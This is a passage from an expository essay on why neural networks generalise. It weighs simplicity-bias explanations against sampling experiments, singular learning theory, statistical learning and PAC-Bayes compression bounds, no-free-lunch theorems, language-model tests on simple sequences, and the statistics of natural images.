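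Drawing random networks until they fitted such data would have taken far too long, so the researchers approximated the sampling probabilities. As a network becomes wider, the outputs of its random versions approach a Gaussian process, in which the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The researchers used this distribution to estimate how often sampling would produce each function.

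The estimated probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude and were much higher for functions with low error and low complexity. The functions most probable under sampling were also the ones training found most often. This held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs (which process text one word at a time), and for several variants of stochastic gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues concluded that stochastic gradient descent is not the primary source of the preference, though batch size, learning rate and the choice of optimiser had smaller effects, which they call second-order.

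These experiments had only two classes each and used fairly wide networks to make the approximation accurate. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models, and in the toy linear model, training from random weights and sampling give exactly the same distribution. Some agreement is therefore unsurprising, and it may not extend to networks whose features change substantially during training. The paper also cites Wenzel and others, who found larger differences between training and sampling when they used a different method to estimate the sampling probabilities for networks of finite width.

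### Searching at random for networks that fit

Guess & Check avoids the approximation by drawing random networks. The volume hypothesis is that good solutions occupy far more of the parameter space than bad ones. Alexander and colleagues describe two experimental studies of it with opposite results. Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that Guess & Check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks became wider. Peleg and Hein (2024) identified confounding factors in that experiment and found that Guess & Check did worse than gradient descent. Greater width helped gradient descent but not Guess & Check. Greater depth made both worse, but they treated this result with caution because it conflicts with much other evidence.

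The disagreement is hard to settle on realistic tasks, because random search quickly becomes impossible. Mingard and colleagues cite a bound which implies that, if random networks that fit $m$ examples have an average test error of $\varepsilon$, the probability of drawing one is at most roughly $e^{-m\varepsilon}$. With 1,000 examples and an error of 5 per cent, at most about one draw in $5 \times 10^{21}$ would fit. Even if Guess & Check generalised well, gradient descent would still be needed in practice to find a solution.

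Alexander and colleagues therefore analysed a simpler problem mathematically, that of recovering a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The model is a product of several weight matrices, sometimes with activation functions between them. They proved that if the activation function is antisymmetric, like tanh or the linear function, Guess & Check gets worse as the weight matrices become wider. As the width goes to infinity, it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent from small starting weights generalises well on such problems, so Guess & Check is provably worse than gradient descent in some cases. They know of no earlier such proof.

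Depth has the opposite effect to width. With linear activation and a suitable rescaling of the weights, Guess & Check generalises better with more layers, until it generalises perfectly. In the paper's experiments with this kind of model, Guess & Check improved with depth and got worse with width, while gradient descent generalised well throughout.

A matrix with one missing entry gives a sense of why width and depth differ:

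$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & w \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the matrix has rank one, $w$ must be 4. When the model multiplies two very wide random matrices, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms. The four entries then behave almost like independent normal random variables, so knowing three of them barely helps predict the fourth. When the model multiplies many random matrices, each multiplication tends to stretch some directions more than others. These differences compound until the product has nearly rank one, and the three known entries then largely determine $w$.

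In this problem, unlike in the toy dataset, training and test examples have no direct overlap that could serve as a shared feature, because Alexander and colleagues test the model on measurements at right angles to all the training measurements. The model can succeed only if its layers favour matrices of low rank. Both sampling from a deep model and gradient descent from small starting weights produce this preference. But Guess & Check draws weights of ordinary size, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage of gradient descent comes from following gradients and how much from starting with small weights.

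### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, is a mathematical theory of models like neural networks, in which many parameter settings can compute the same function. Around some solutions, large changes to the parameters can leave the function almost unchanged. Random settings are more likely to fall near these solutions, and with enough data, Bayesian sampling is more likely to pick them than other solutions that fit equally well. These results suggest but don't establish that the theory explains why networks tend to learn simple functions.

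Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2020 comparison of training with sampling, objects that singular learning theory does not itself supply a simplicity bias. A model with one parameter illustrates the problem. Let $g$ be a simple function and $h$ a complicated one, and suppose the model computes

$$(1 - w)\,g + w\,h, \qquad w = u^3,$$

where training adjusts $u$ and random values of $u$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model is within 0.001 of $g$, in the sense that $w < 0.001$, whenever $u$ is below 0.1, which is 10 per cent of the time. It is equally close to $h$ only 0.03 per cent of the time. But if we define $w = 1 - u^3$ instead, the model can express exactly the same functions, and the two percentages change places. The theory applies equally well to both versions, but one favours the simple function and the other the complicated one.

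A defender of the theory can reply that it is meant to explain how the way a model turns parameters into functions creates a preference, not to show that every such model prefers simple functions. One can then investigate which functions real networks favour, and the measurements of the function prior suggest that ordinary networks favour those with short descriptions. This defence is reasonable, but it concedes Skalse's main point, because the simplicity bias then comes from facts about particular architectures. Someone could also define a simple function as one around which the parameters can move freely. The preference for simplicity would then follow from the theory, but, as with Marty and colleagues' measure, simplicity would depend on the learner, and one would still have to show that functions that are simple in this sense predict well.

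### What remains for gradient descent to explain

The Boolean experiment seems to support the network's prior over the training procedure as the source of the preference, but the poor generalisation with $\sigma_w = 8$ is consistent with both explanations, because $\sigma_w$ affects training as well as the prior. In very deep tanh networks with large weights, the outputs for different inputs become unrelated, and so do the gradients. Mingard and colleagues cite a theorem about the neural tangent kernel, the table of inner products between the gradients of the network's output for different inputs. According to the theorem, these gradients are at right angles to each other in the limit of great depth and large weights. Coherence is then as low as it can be, so Chatterjee's account also predicts that the network will memorise its examples.

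In ReLU networks, changing the scale of the starting weights, $\sigma_w$, hardly changes the function prior. According to the replies to reviewers in the *Peer Review File*, these networks generalised worse as $\sigma_w$ increased when trained with squared loss, but continued to perform well with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The prior cannot explain this difference, because it does not depend on the loss. Similarly, when the toy model's fifth weight started at −3, only training with logistic loss eventually corrected the mistake on the test example.

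Changes to the training procedure also affect what a given network learns. In Chatterjee and Zielinski's experiments, ResNet-50 memorised noise images when trained with the average gradient but not with the median, which a fixed prior does not explain. However, using the median instead of the average hardly affected test accuracy when half the images were noise, as one would expect if the training procedure has only a secondary effect on generalisation.

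Mingard and colleagues use the prior to explain only why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. They expect feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representation of the inputs, to be important in explaining why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. Infinitely wide networks of the kind they used for comparison do not learn features. In their replies to the referees, they report that such networks generalise reasonably well, but typically not quite as well as networks that do learn features. They also suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces.

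This division suits small problems better than large ones. A network with a fixed representation can classify handwritten digits well, so feature learning can look like a refinement. If a task is too hard for a fixed representation, the process that builds the features helps explain why the network generalises at all. None of the comparisons between training and sampling covers such a task.

In the account based on shared features, averaging gradients is not the only possible source of the preference, because sampling also favours the common feature in the toy model, as gradient descent does. The two methods can still give different results. In the matrix problem, when the model is wide, gradient descent from small weights finds the common structure but random search does not.

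## Whether any theorem links simplicity to good prediction

The third premise of the Occam argument is that simple models predict new data better. The argument needs this premise whether the preference for simple functions comes from gradient descent or from the network itself. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical framework for machine learning, has theorems that link simplicity to good prediction, but they are about classes of models rather than single functions such as a trained network.

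### Why small classes generalise

Suppose a classifier has a true risk above $\varepsilon$, so it mislabels more than a share $\varepsilon$ of new examples. The chance that it labels $m$ independent examples correctly is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. A learner that can choose from a class $\mathcal{H}$ of $|\mathcal{H}|$ classifiers has more chances to find a bad one that fits by luck, but the probability that the class contains one is still at most $|\mathcal{H}|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class that fits all $m$ examples has a true risk of at most

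$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a class of $2^{5{,}000}$ classifiers gives a bound of about 7 per cent. A class of $2^{50{,}000}$ gives about 69 per cent, which is worse than guessing between two equally common labels. A class of that size could contain a different classifier for every possible two-class labelling of the examples, so a perfect fit would be unsurprising. The small Inception network has 1,649,402 parameters. If each takes 32 bits, the network has up to $2^{52{,}780{,}864}$ settings, and the formula gives a bound of 732, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

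If the classifier makes some mistakes in training, a similar argument shows that its true risk exceeds its training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For infinite classes, such as the linear classifiers, the theory replaces the number of classifiers with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples for which the class can produce every possible labelling. A class has uniform convergence if, given enough examples, the training errors of all its classifiers are probably close to their true risks at the same time. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory states that, for two-class problems, a class has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

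### A justification that does not assume a simple world

In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) uses these theorems to defend a version of Occam's razor. A learner starts with some beliefs about the problem and has to express them as a class of classifiers. A reasonable aim is to find, with high probability, nearly the best classifier in that class, whatever distribution produces the data. Only classes of finite capacity allow such a guarantee, and lower capacity makes it stronger. A learner who wants the guarantee therefore has a reason to choose the simplest class compatible with their beliefs.

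The guarantee holds for every distribution, so this argument does not assume that the world is simple. However, the guarantee is only that the result will be close to the best in the class, which may itself be poor. For example, the best linear classifier did poorly at telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. With enough training examples, a high training error would show that the class is too simple. The learner's existing beliefs about the problem therefore limit how far to pursue simplicity.

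The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that for every domain where a simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate. Sterkenburg accepts this and concludes that no theorem can show that simple classes work well everywhere. His justification is conditional, in that it shows how people can make the best use of the assumptions they already have.

A sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026), extends the argument to learners that trade some fit for simplicity. Suppose one classifier comes from a class of $2^{1{,}000}$ and mislabels 8 per cent of 50,000 training examples, while another comes from a class of $2^{50{,}000}$ and fits them all. The square-root formula bounds the true risk of the first at about 16 per cent and that of the second at 59 per cent, so a learner that selects for the best guarantee should choose the first. Again,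 the reasoning does not assume that the truth is simple.

Neither argument applies to an interpolating network. The class of functions it can represent is too large for the first argument. The second requires giving up some fit to the training data, and an interpolating network fits that data exactly.

### From classes to single functions

In a preprint of August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that "simple" describes classes of low capacity in the classical theory, but in recent explanations of generalisation it describes single functions that have a small norm, are smooth or have a short description. They know of no theorem for single functions comparable to the classical results for classes. They therefore argue that calling these functions simple makes a substantive assumption, that some functions are better than others, look like an application of a familiar principle.

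The classical theorems do not carry over because their guarantee depends on how many classifiers the learner could have returned, not on the complexity of the one it did return. Suppose the class contains a single classifier, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Then $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is zero, and if the classifier fits 50,000 examples, its true risk is below 0.01 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however complicated it is.

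Short descriptions matter only because there are few of them. Fewer than $2^{n+1}$ bit strings have length $n$ or less, so the functions with short descriptions form a small class. Blumer and colleagues used a result of this kind in 1987 to argue that Occam's razor leads to hypotheses that predict well. But Judea Pearl had pointed out in 1978 that the role of simplicity in such arguments is "only incidental", because any other class with the same number of functions would work as well. As Sterkenburg reports, Herrmann later made the same point with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which selects small classes of functions that have long descriptions and has a similar guarantee.

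For instance, one could generate $2^{5{,}000}$ two-class classifiers by tossing a coin for every possible image. Nearly all of them would be extremely complicated, but the bound of 7 per cent would apply to any that fitted the 50,000 examples. However, the chance of even one fitting is at most $2^{-45{,}000}$. The bound is equally valid for classes of strange or natural functions, but only a class that suits the problem is likely to contain a function that fits.

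### Simplicity as ease of refutation

There might be a reason to prefer simple functions that does not depend on a theorem about prediction. The philosopher Karl Popper held that science progresses by rejecting hypotheses that conflict with the evidence, and that scientists should replace a rejected hypothesis with the simplest one that fits, because simpler hypotheses are easier to refute. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) interprets training in this way, treating each setting of the weights as a hypothesis about how labels depend on inputs. Gradient descent rejects one hypothesis in favour of another with lower training error, and implicit regularisation steers the choice towards weights with a small norm.

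Buchholz and Raidl also distinguish the simplicity of a class of functions from that of a single function. The VC dimension describes a class, whereas they take Popper's simplicity to be a property of one hypothesis. Researchers who restrict the class impose simplicity before training, while in a neural network it emerges during training. Buchholz and Raidl conclude that the VC dimension is of little use for understanding neural networks, but that Popper's advice still describes what the networks do.

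However, Popper's own example compares two classes of curves, linear and quadratic. Three points that do not lie on a line refute the hypothesis that a law is linear, but it takes at least four to refute the hypothesis that it is quadratic. The linear class is easier to refute because it has lower capacity, meaning that it can fit fewer sets of points. A single line and a single parabola are equally easy to refute, since one accurate point off the curve is enough. Ease of refutation therefore gives no clear reason to prefer one fully specified function to another.

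The comparison with science is also loose, as Buchholz and Raidl partly acknowledge. Scientists look for new evidence that might refute a hypothesis, whereas training usually reuses a fixed set of examples. A step of stochastic gradient descent can also increase the training error, so training does not always replace a hypothesis with a better one. The interpretation describes a preference for small norms without showing that this preference improves prediction.

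### The limits of uniform convergence

Some theorems do involve a property of the trained network, such as the norm of its weights or the margin by which it classifies the examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues say these are still theorems about classes, because they use the norm to define a set of networks and then prove uniform convergence for the whole set. They also cite Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) for the point that such bounds are typically vacuous for interpolating networks, meaning the bounds allow any error rate.

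In the toy model, this can happen even if the class contains only functions that training would return. Each of the 100 training examples combines a weak common feature of size 0.05 with a random vector of length about 1 in 100,000 dimensions. In the smallest-norm exact fit, the common feature contributes 0.2 to the output on each training example and the random vector contributes 0.8. On a new example, the common feature still contributes 0.2, and the memorised vectors add random noise of only about 0.025. The fitted model therefore classifies practically every new example correctly.

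If we reverse the random vector in every training example but keep the common feature and the labels, the same model outputs $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ times the label, so it gets all 100 altered examples wrong. The altered examples were as likely as the originals to be drawn as the training set. So for practically any training set, there is another function that training could have returned, which makes almost no errors on new data but gets every example in that set wrong. Uniform convergence fails here because it requires training error and true risk to be close for every function in the class, and for this function they differ by almost the maximum possible.

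The function that training returns still predicts very well. Uniform convergence cannot explain this by the function's small norm, because the function that fails on the training set has almost exactly the same norm. A successful theorem has to distinguish between functions in the same class.

### A bound that depends on the chosen function

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson argues that such a theorem has existed for decades. Before seeing the data, one gives every function $h$ a positive weight $P(h)$, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The class may be infinite, provided that one can list its members. In the earlier argument, every function had the same share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. If function $h$ instead gets the share $\delta P(h)$, the total is still at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function then satisfies

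$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}},$$

where $R(h)$ is the true risk and $\hat{R}(h)$ is the training error. For a function that fits every example, the same reasoning gives a true risk of at most $(\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta})/m$.

To bring in description length, suppose each function has a name made of bits, and no name is the beginning of another. If the name of $h$ has $\ell(h)$ bits, the weights $P(h) = 2^{-\ell(h)}$ add up to at most 1, and $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} = \ell(h)\ln 2$. A function with a 5,000-bit name that fits 50,000 examples therefore has the same 7 per cent bound as before, even if the network could have computed far more functions. To calculate the bound, one can train a network with any method, measure its training error and use the size of its compressed file, plus a small correction, as the length of its name.

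Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". His bound can differ between the two networks in the experiment with random labels, because the network trained on true labels may have a short description, while the one that memorised random labels cannot.

PAC-Bayes bounds refine this approach for cases where many functions would do equally well. If $Q$ is a distribution over good functions, the term $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which measures how far $Q$ departs from the probabilities $P$ chosen in advance. If 1,024 settings of a network's weights are equally good and have names of equal length, choosing one at random saves ten bits compared with naming a particular one. The bound then applies to the average performance of functions drawn from $Q$.

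### How far trained networks compress

These bounds are useful only if trained networks have short descriptions. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) obtained the first error bounds below 100 per cent for networks of practical size by compressing the networks after training, but described the results as "far from tight". In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) improved on these bounds by making networks compressible from the start.

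They did not adjust all $D$ weights $\theta$ of a network freely. They started from random weights $\theta_0$ and trained a much shorter list of numbers $w$, with

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw,$$

where $P$ is now a fixed random matrix. They then rounded the entries of $w$ to a few values, which they also learned, and gave the most common values the shortest codes. Their best compressed network for MNIST took up only 0.38 kilobytes. A list of the 60,000 training labels would take about 25 kilobytes.

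The table shows the resulting upper limits on test error, in per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the third column, the code does not depend on any images. In the fourth column, compression starts from a network already trained on another dataset, and in the last column, it starts from a network trained on part of the same dataset.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Code fixed without data | Code based on another dataset | Code based on part of the training set |
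|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90 | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 99 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

Wilson cites the bound of 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10 as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight. But Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, argued that bounds of this type do not explain generalisation. Nearly all the learning can happen while the first part of the data is being used to shape the code, and the bound covers only what is learned afterwards. At the extreme, computing it amounts to testing a finished network on held-out images. The more relevant bound is 58.2 per cent, which is well below the error from random guessing but far above the 14 per cent test error that the small Inception network reached without regularisers.

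The bounds with a fixed code change as they should when the data change. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every bound rose to 100 per cent, because a description that fit the labels was larger than the training data. When they scrambled the positions of the pixels, convolutional networks lost their advantage over fully connected ones, both in compressed size and in the bound. The choice between stochastic gradient descent and gradient descent on the whole training set made little difference. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bounds were 74.7 and 75.3 per cent respectively.

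However, the guarantee applies to the compressed network, not the one practitioners would use. The best network for ImageNet took up 46 kilobytes, and its bound was about 94 per cent. By the square-root formula, a description of this length adds about 32 percentage points to the training error. Most of the bound must therefore come from mistakes on the training images, even though standard networks can fit these images almost perfectly. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) objects that such a bound arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme instead of explaining how the original network generalises. It also reports that the complexity term barely changed as the training set grew.

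Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the link between compressed and uncompressed networks is an open question, and that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better. Wilson reports that more recent bounds become tighter as networks grow, and that researchers have extended the method to language models with billions of parameters and obtained non-vacuous bounds. The extension required changes to the theory, because the usual loss for text has no upper limit and the tokens in a text are not independent.

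### Codes with short names for bizarre functions

The description-length bound is valid for any code, as long as nobody adjusts the code to the training data. Suppose someone picks a two-class classifier by tossing a coin for every possible image and gives it the one-bit name 0. Every other function keeps its old name with a 1 in front, which makes it one bit longer. If the random classifier happened to fit 50,000 examples, the bound on its true risk would be below 0.01 per cent. The bound is therefore tighter for a function that was given a short name in advance, whether or not anyone would call the function simple.

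The name must be chosen before training. If networks could be named 0 after training, one that had memorised random labels would also get a bound below 0.01 per cent, although it is wrong about as often as a random guess.

Description length is relative to a language because the code can be chosen freely, and this freedom also supports the objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues. In a footnote on the compression bounds, they argue that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, and that this is an assumption about the learning problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length. Any method of prediction, even a bad one, can therefore be said to have some simplicity bias, so saying that a method has one does not by itself explain why it predicts well.

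Wilson's side can reasonably answer that the codes in these experiments are standard methods for compressing numbers, and nobody designed them to give short descriptions to functions that classify photographs. Trained networks turned out to have short descriptions in these codes, but they could easily have had only long ones. In any code fixed in advance, fewer than $2^{5{,}001}$ functions have descriptions of 5,000 bits or less. If the labels of 50,000 examples in two classes were random, the chance that any of these functions fitted them would be less than $2^{-44{,}999}$. Someone who finds a 5,000-bit description that fits has therefore found a real regularity. A code that gave short descriptions to bizarre functions instead would be just as valid, but its bounds for trained networks would be vacuous.

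The objection therefore needs a qualification. Once someone has measured the length of a network's description, they don't have to assume that it is short. The guarantee then needs only one assumption about the world, that the examples are drawn independently from a single source. In this sense there is a theorem about single functions. But it compares functions only relative to a code, and it relies on the limit on how many functions can have equally short descriptions, which is the same counting argument that applies to classes.

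Sterkenburg and colleagues also suggest that Wilson's bound may belong to the classical tradition. A learner that minimised the bound would trade fit for a shorter description, as in Sterkenburg's argument for regularisation. The compressed networks of Lotfi and colleagues make this trade. An interpolating network instead fits every training label, which matters when some labels are wrong.

If a random 10 per cent of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, an exact fit needs an average of 0.47 bits per example. This keeps the bound on the error above about 33 per cent, although the error of the interpolating toy model can approach the minimum of 10 per cent. The bound is correct but doesn't capture most of what makes interpolation benign, because it increases with every bit used to memorise noise, even when the memorised part hardly affects predictions. Wilson points out that measures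 related to these bounds get worse as researchers alter more of the CIFAR-10 labels, and so does test accuracy. This is evidence that the bounds move in the right direction, but it does not close the gap between the bounds and the actual error.

Even a tight bound would only guarantee that a network with a short description predicts well, much as a good result on held-out images does. It would not explain why training found such a network. Shared features could be the reason, since they shorten the description and also dominate the average gradient. The bound also would not explain why a function with a short description can fit the labels. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, but no theorem about description length can establish that the data have this structure.

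## What has to be true of the data for simple models to predict well

Whether a function with a short description fits the labels depends on the data. We can easily describe a world in which no preference among functions, including a preference for simple ones, would improve predictions.

### Three unseen inputs

Suppose a learner has seen the labels of some inputs and must predict the labels of three more, each 0 or 1. There are eight possible labelings of the three. Whether the learner predicts 0 or 1 for an input, it is right in four of the eight labelings. Any set of three predictions therefore gets 12 out of 24 right across all the labelings, or half. If the eight labelings are equally likely whatever labels the learner has already seen, those labels don't help it predict the rest.

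This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s. By this theorem, every learner labels half of the unseen examples correctly on average across all possible two-class problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also describes a version without averaging. For every learner, there is a problem on which it will probably do badly, although some other learner gets everything right.

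A simplicity bias can still help if the eight labelings are not equally likely. Suppose all the labels seen so far were 0, so a learner that prefers simple functions predicts 0 for the other three inputs. If those three labels are all 0 half the time, and the other seven labelings are equally likely the rest of the time, this learner is right 71 per cent of the time on average. A learner with the opposite preference, which predicts 1 for all three, is right 29 per cent of the time. If the three labels are all 1 half the time instead, the two figures are swapped. The bias therefore helps only if real targets tend to be simple in the same sense as the functions the learner prefers.

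### How far real labels compress

Short descriptions are so few that nearly all the labelings in the theorem's average have none. Goldblum and colleagues use this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If $n$ examples have random labels from $C$ classes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss of every classifier $p$ is at least

$$\ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + c\Big).$$

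Here $K(p)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier, $c$ is a small constant, and $\ln C$ is the loss from random guessing. A classifier therefore needs a long description to fit random labels better than guessing does. With 50,000 images, each randomly assigned one of ten labels, guessing has a loss of 2.30, and a classifier with a 10,000-bit description cannot get below about 2.16.

The same reasoning shows that a classifier with a short description and a low loss can compress the labels. Goldblum and colleagues tested this on real data using the compression method of Lotfi and colleagues. They trained fully connected networks on several tables of data and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For most of the tables and both image datasets, the compressed network and the corrections to its predictions took up far less space than a plain list of the labels, which for CIFAR-10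 is about 21 kilobytes. They could therefore reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random.

This shows that the real world differs from the theorem's average case, but the test is easy to pass. Any network that beats guessing will compress the labels if the dataset is large enough, so passing shows little more than that networks can learn these datasets. It does not show that the simplest function that fits the data is the best predictor.

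Another of their experiments is more informative, because the network was a poor match for the data. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks rely on relationships between neighbouring pixels, which were meaningless in these images. The networks still predicted well, and the compression bounds came close to their test error. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a general preference for low complexity almost entirely explains this success. The result is good evidence that datasets from different fields share some structure that networks can use, though other methods might use it better.

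### Language models and simple sequences

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether language models assign higher probabilities to simpler sequences. They generated number sequences from formulas that combined the number 2 and the position $i$ by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

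GPT-3's preference for simple sequences might come from its training text, so the researchers also tested GPT-2 with random weights. Each sequence had ten tokens, drawn from two kinds, and its complexity was the length of the shortest block that generates it by repetition. Ten zeros have complexity 1, and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained networks already produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and training on text strengthened this preference. No network can predict the next token better than chance on average over all possible ten-token sequences, but the untrained networks did so on the simple ones.

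The result for untrained networks agrees with Mingard and colleagues' measurements of the function prior, and it concerns the networks rather than the data. The effect of training does reflect the data, because it suggests that a model predicts human text better if it assigns a higher probability to repetition. But text may be repetitive even if the function that separates photographs of cats from those of dogs is complicated.

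### A simple world

Real data may suit a simplicity bias because nature is simple. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, discuss an argument of this kind by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick. A function of $n$ yes-or-no variables is a table of $2^n$ answers, so describing a network that computes an arbitrary one takes at least $2^n$ bits. For more than 260 variables, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe. Networks of feasible size can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of all functions. Physicists need very few of them, however, because the functions that give the energy of a physical system are typically polynomials of low degree, often with symmetries and with interactions only between neighbours. A quadratic polynomial in 260 variables has 34,191 coefficients, or 780 if the variables form a line and only neighbours interact.

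This explains well why small networks can solve problems in physics. Batterman and Woodward object that it doesn't explain why networks succeed with photographs, because the functions that recognise objects are probably complicated and unlike those in physics. A cat obeys simple physical laws, but it doesn't follow that there is a simple rule for recognising cats from pixels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a more general proposal by the philosopher E. K. Chen (2025), that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that this principle has no ultimate justification, but argues that we have to adopt some fundamental principle to explain how learning from experience works, and that this one is a good candidate. But a principle about what it is reasonable to believe does not explain why a network's predictions come true. That would require the world to actually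 be simple, which Sterkenburg and colleagues find hard to accept as a general claim. If we treat the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple, we need further evidence of that simplicity before we can use it to explain the success.

### Datasets that people have arranged

People may also make the data simple when they choose what to photograph, which categories to use and which examples to include. Batterman and Woodward point out that few images in training sets are halfway between a cat and a dog, so most examples lie far from the decision boundary. A boundary can then be slightly wrong without causing many mistakes. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that collecting and organising data can create simple patterns that nobody put there on purpose.

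This explanation is easier to test than the claim that the world as a whole is simple, because one can investigate how people made a particular dataset. But it applies better to some datasets than to others. An image network receives raw pixel values, so people have not picked out the useful features for it. The makers of a dataset of internet text may do little more than collect what others have written. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore expect the importance of data construction to vary between fields.

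### What photographs have in common

Batterman and Woodward look for the explanation in the statistics of images. In the 1990s, Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a park in New Jersey and measured how much the brightness varied at each spatial frequency $k$. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies to fine detail. The strength of the variation followed a power law,

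$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = 0.19.$$

Doubling the frequency divides the strength by about 3.5, whether the detail is coarse or fine, so an enlarged part of a photograph has much the same statistics as the whole. The law held even when Ruderman reduced every pixel to pure black or white, with $\eta$ changing only to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the law with a model in which cardboard shapes of different sizes, each painted a single shade of grey, fall on top of one another at random. Two pixels are equally bright if they lie on the same shape, and their brightnesses are unrelated otherwise. The model produces the power law when the shapes have a suitable mixture of sizes. Real photographs also consist of fairly uniform regions separated by sharp edges, at every scale.

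Levi and Oz found a related law in standard image datasets: most of the eigenvalues of each dataset's covariance matrix fall in proportion to $1/i^{1+\alpha}$, where $i$ is the eigenvalue's rank and $\alpha$ is at most one half. This law cannot explain generalisation by itself, because it does not depend on the labels. Randomising the labels of CIFAR-10 leaves every image unchanged, but networks trained on the random labels predict no better than chance on new images. The law also does not guarantee that memorised noise is harmless. If it held in infinitely many directions, the error from noise in linear regression would not vanish with more data, for the same reason as with eigenvalues of $1/k^2$.

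Batterman and Woodward accept that covariances are not enough to classify images, and argue that networks also learn correlations among three or more pixels. With the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, they calculated how often two pixels a fixed distance apart are both white in each class of handwritten digits, and did the same for three pixels. The three-pixel probabilities distinguished digits such as 4 and 7 much better. Unlike the power law, these differences between classes would disappear if the labels were random. Batterman and Woodward also cite experiments by Refinetti and colleagues with imitations of CIFAR-10 as evidence that networks use such correlations.

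Batterman and Woodward also offer a conjecture about why a preference for small norms might suit photographs. Brightness usually changes little from one pixel to the next, and functions with a small norm also change gradually. But smoothness across the pixels of a single image is different from smoothness in how a classifier's output changes from one image to another. A smooth image could belong to a class with a very irregular boundary, so the conjecture needs a further argument to connect the two.

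Batterman and Woodward point out that in the experiment with random labels, only the data differed between the runs. This convincingly answers the possible objection that structure in the data adds nothing to the explanation because the same facts could be described as a restriction on the functions the network effectively uses. However, their answer does not depend on simplicity, and Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt whether Batterman and Woodward would even call the structure they describe simple.

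### Searching for a better bias

If the usual bias suits images in particular, it should suit some other tasks less well. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by changing the activation function, which determines how a hidden unit responds to its input. In earlier work, they had found that ReLU units are important for the simplicity bias of ordinary networks.

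They represented the activation function by about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. They trained a network with the activation function fixed in an inner loop, and adjusted the function in an outer loop to reduce the loss on held-out examples. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so the search favoured activation functions that helped newly initialised networks to generalise. They measured a trained network's complexity by its total variation, which is how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

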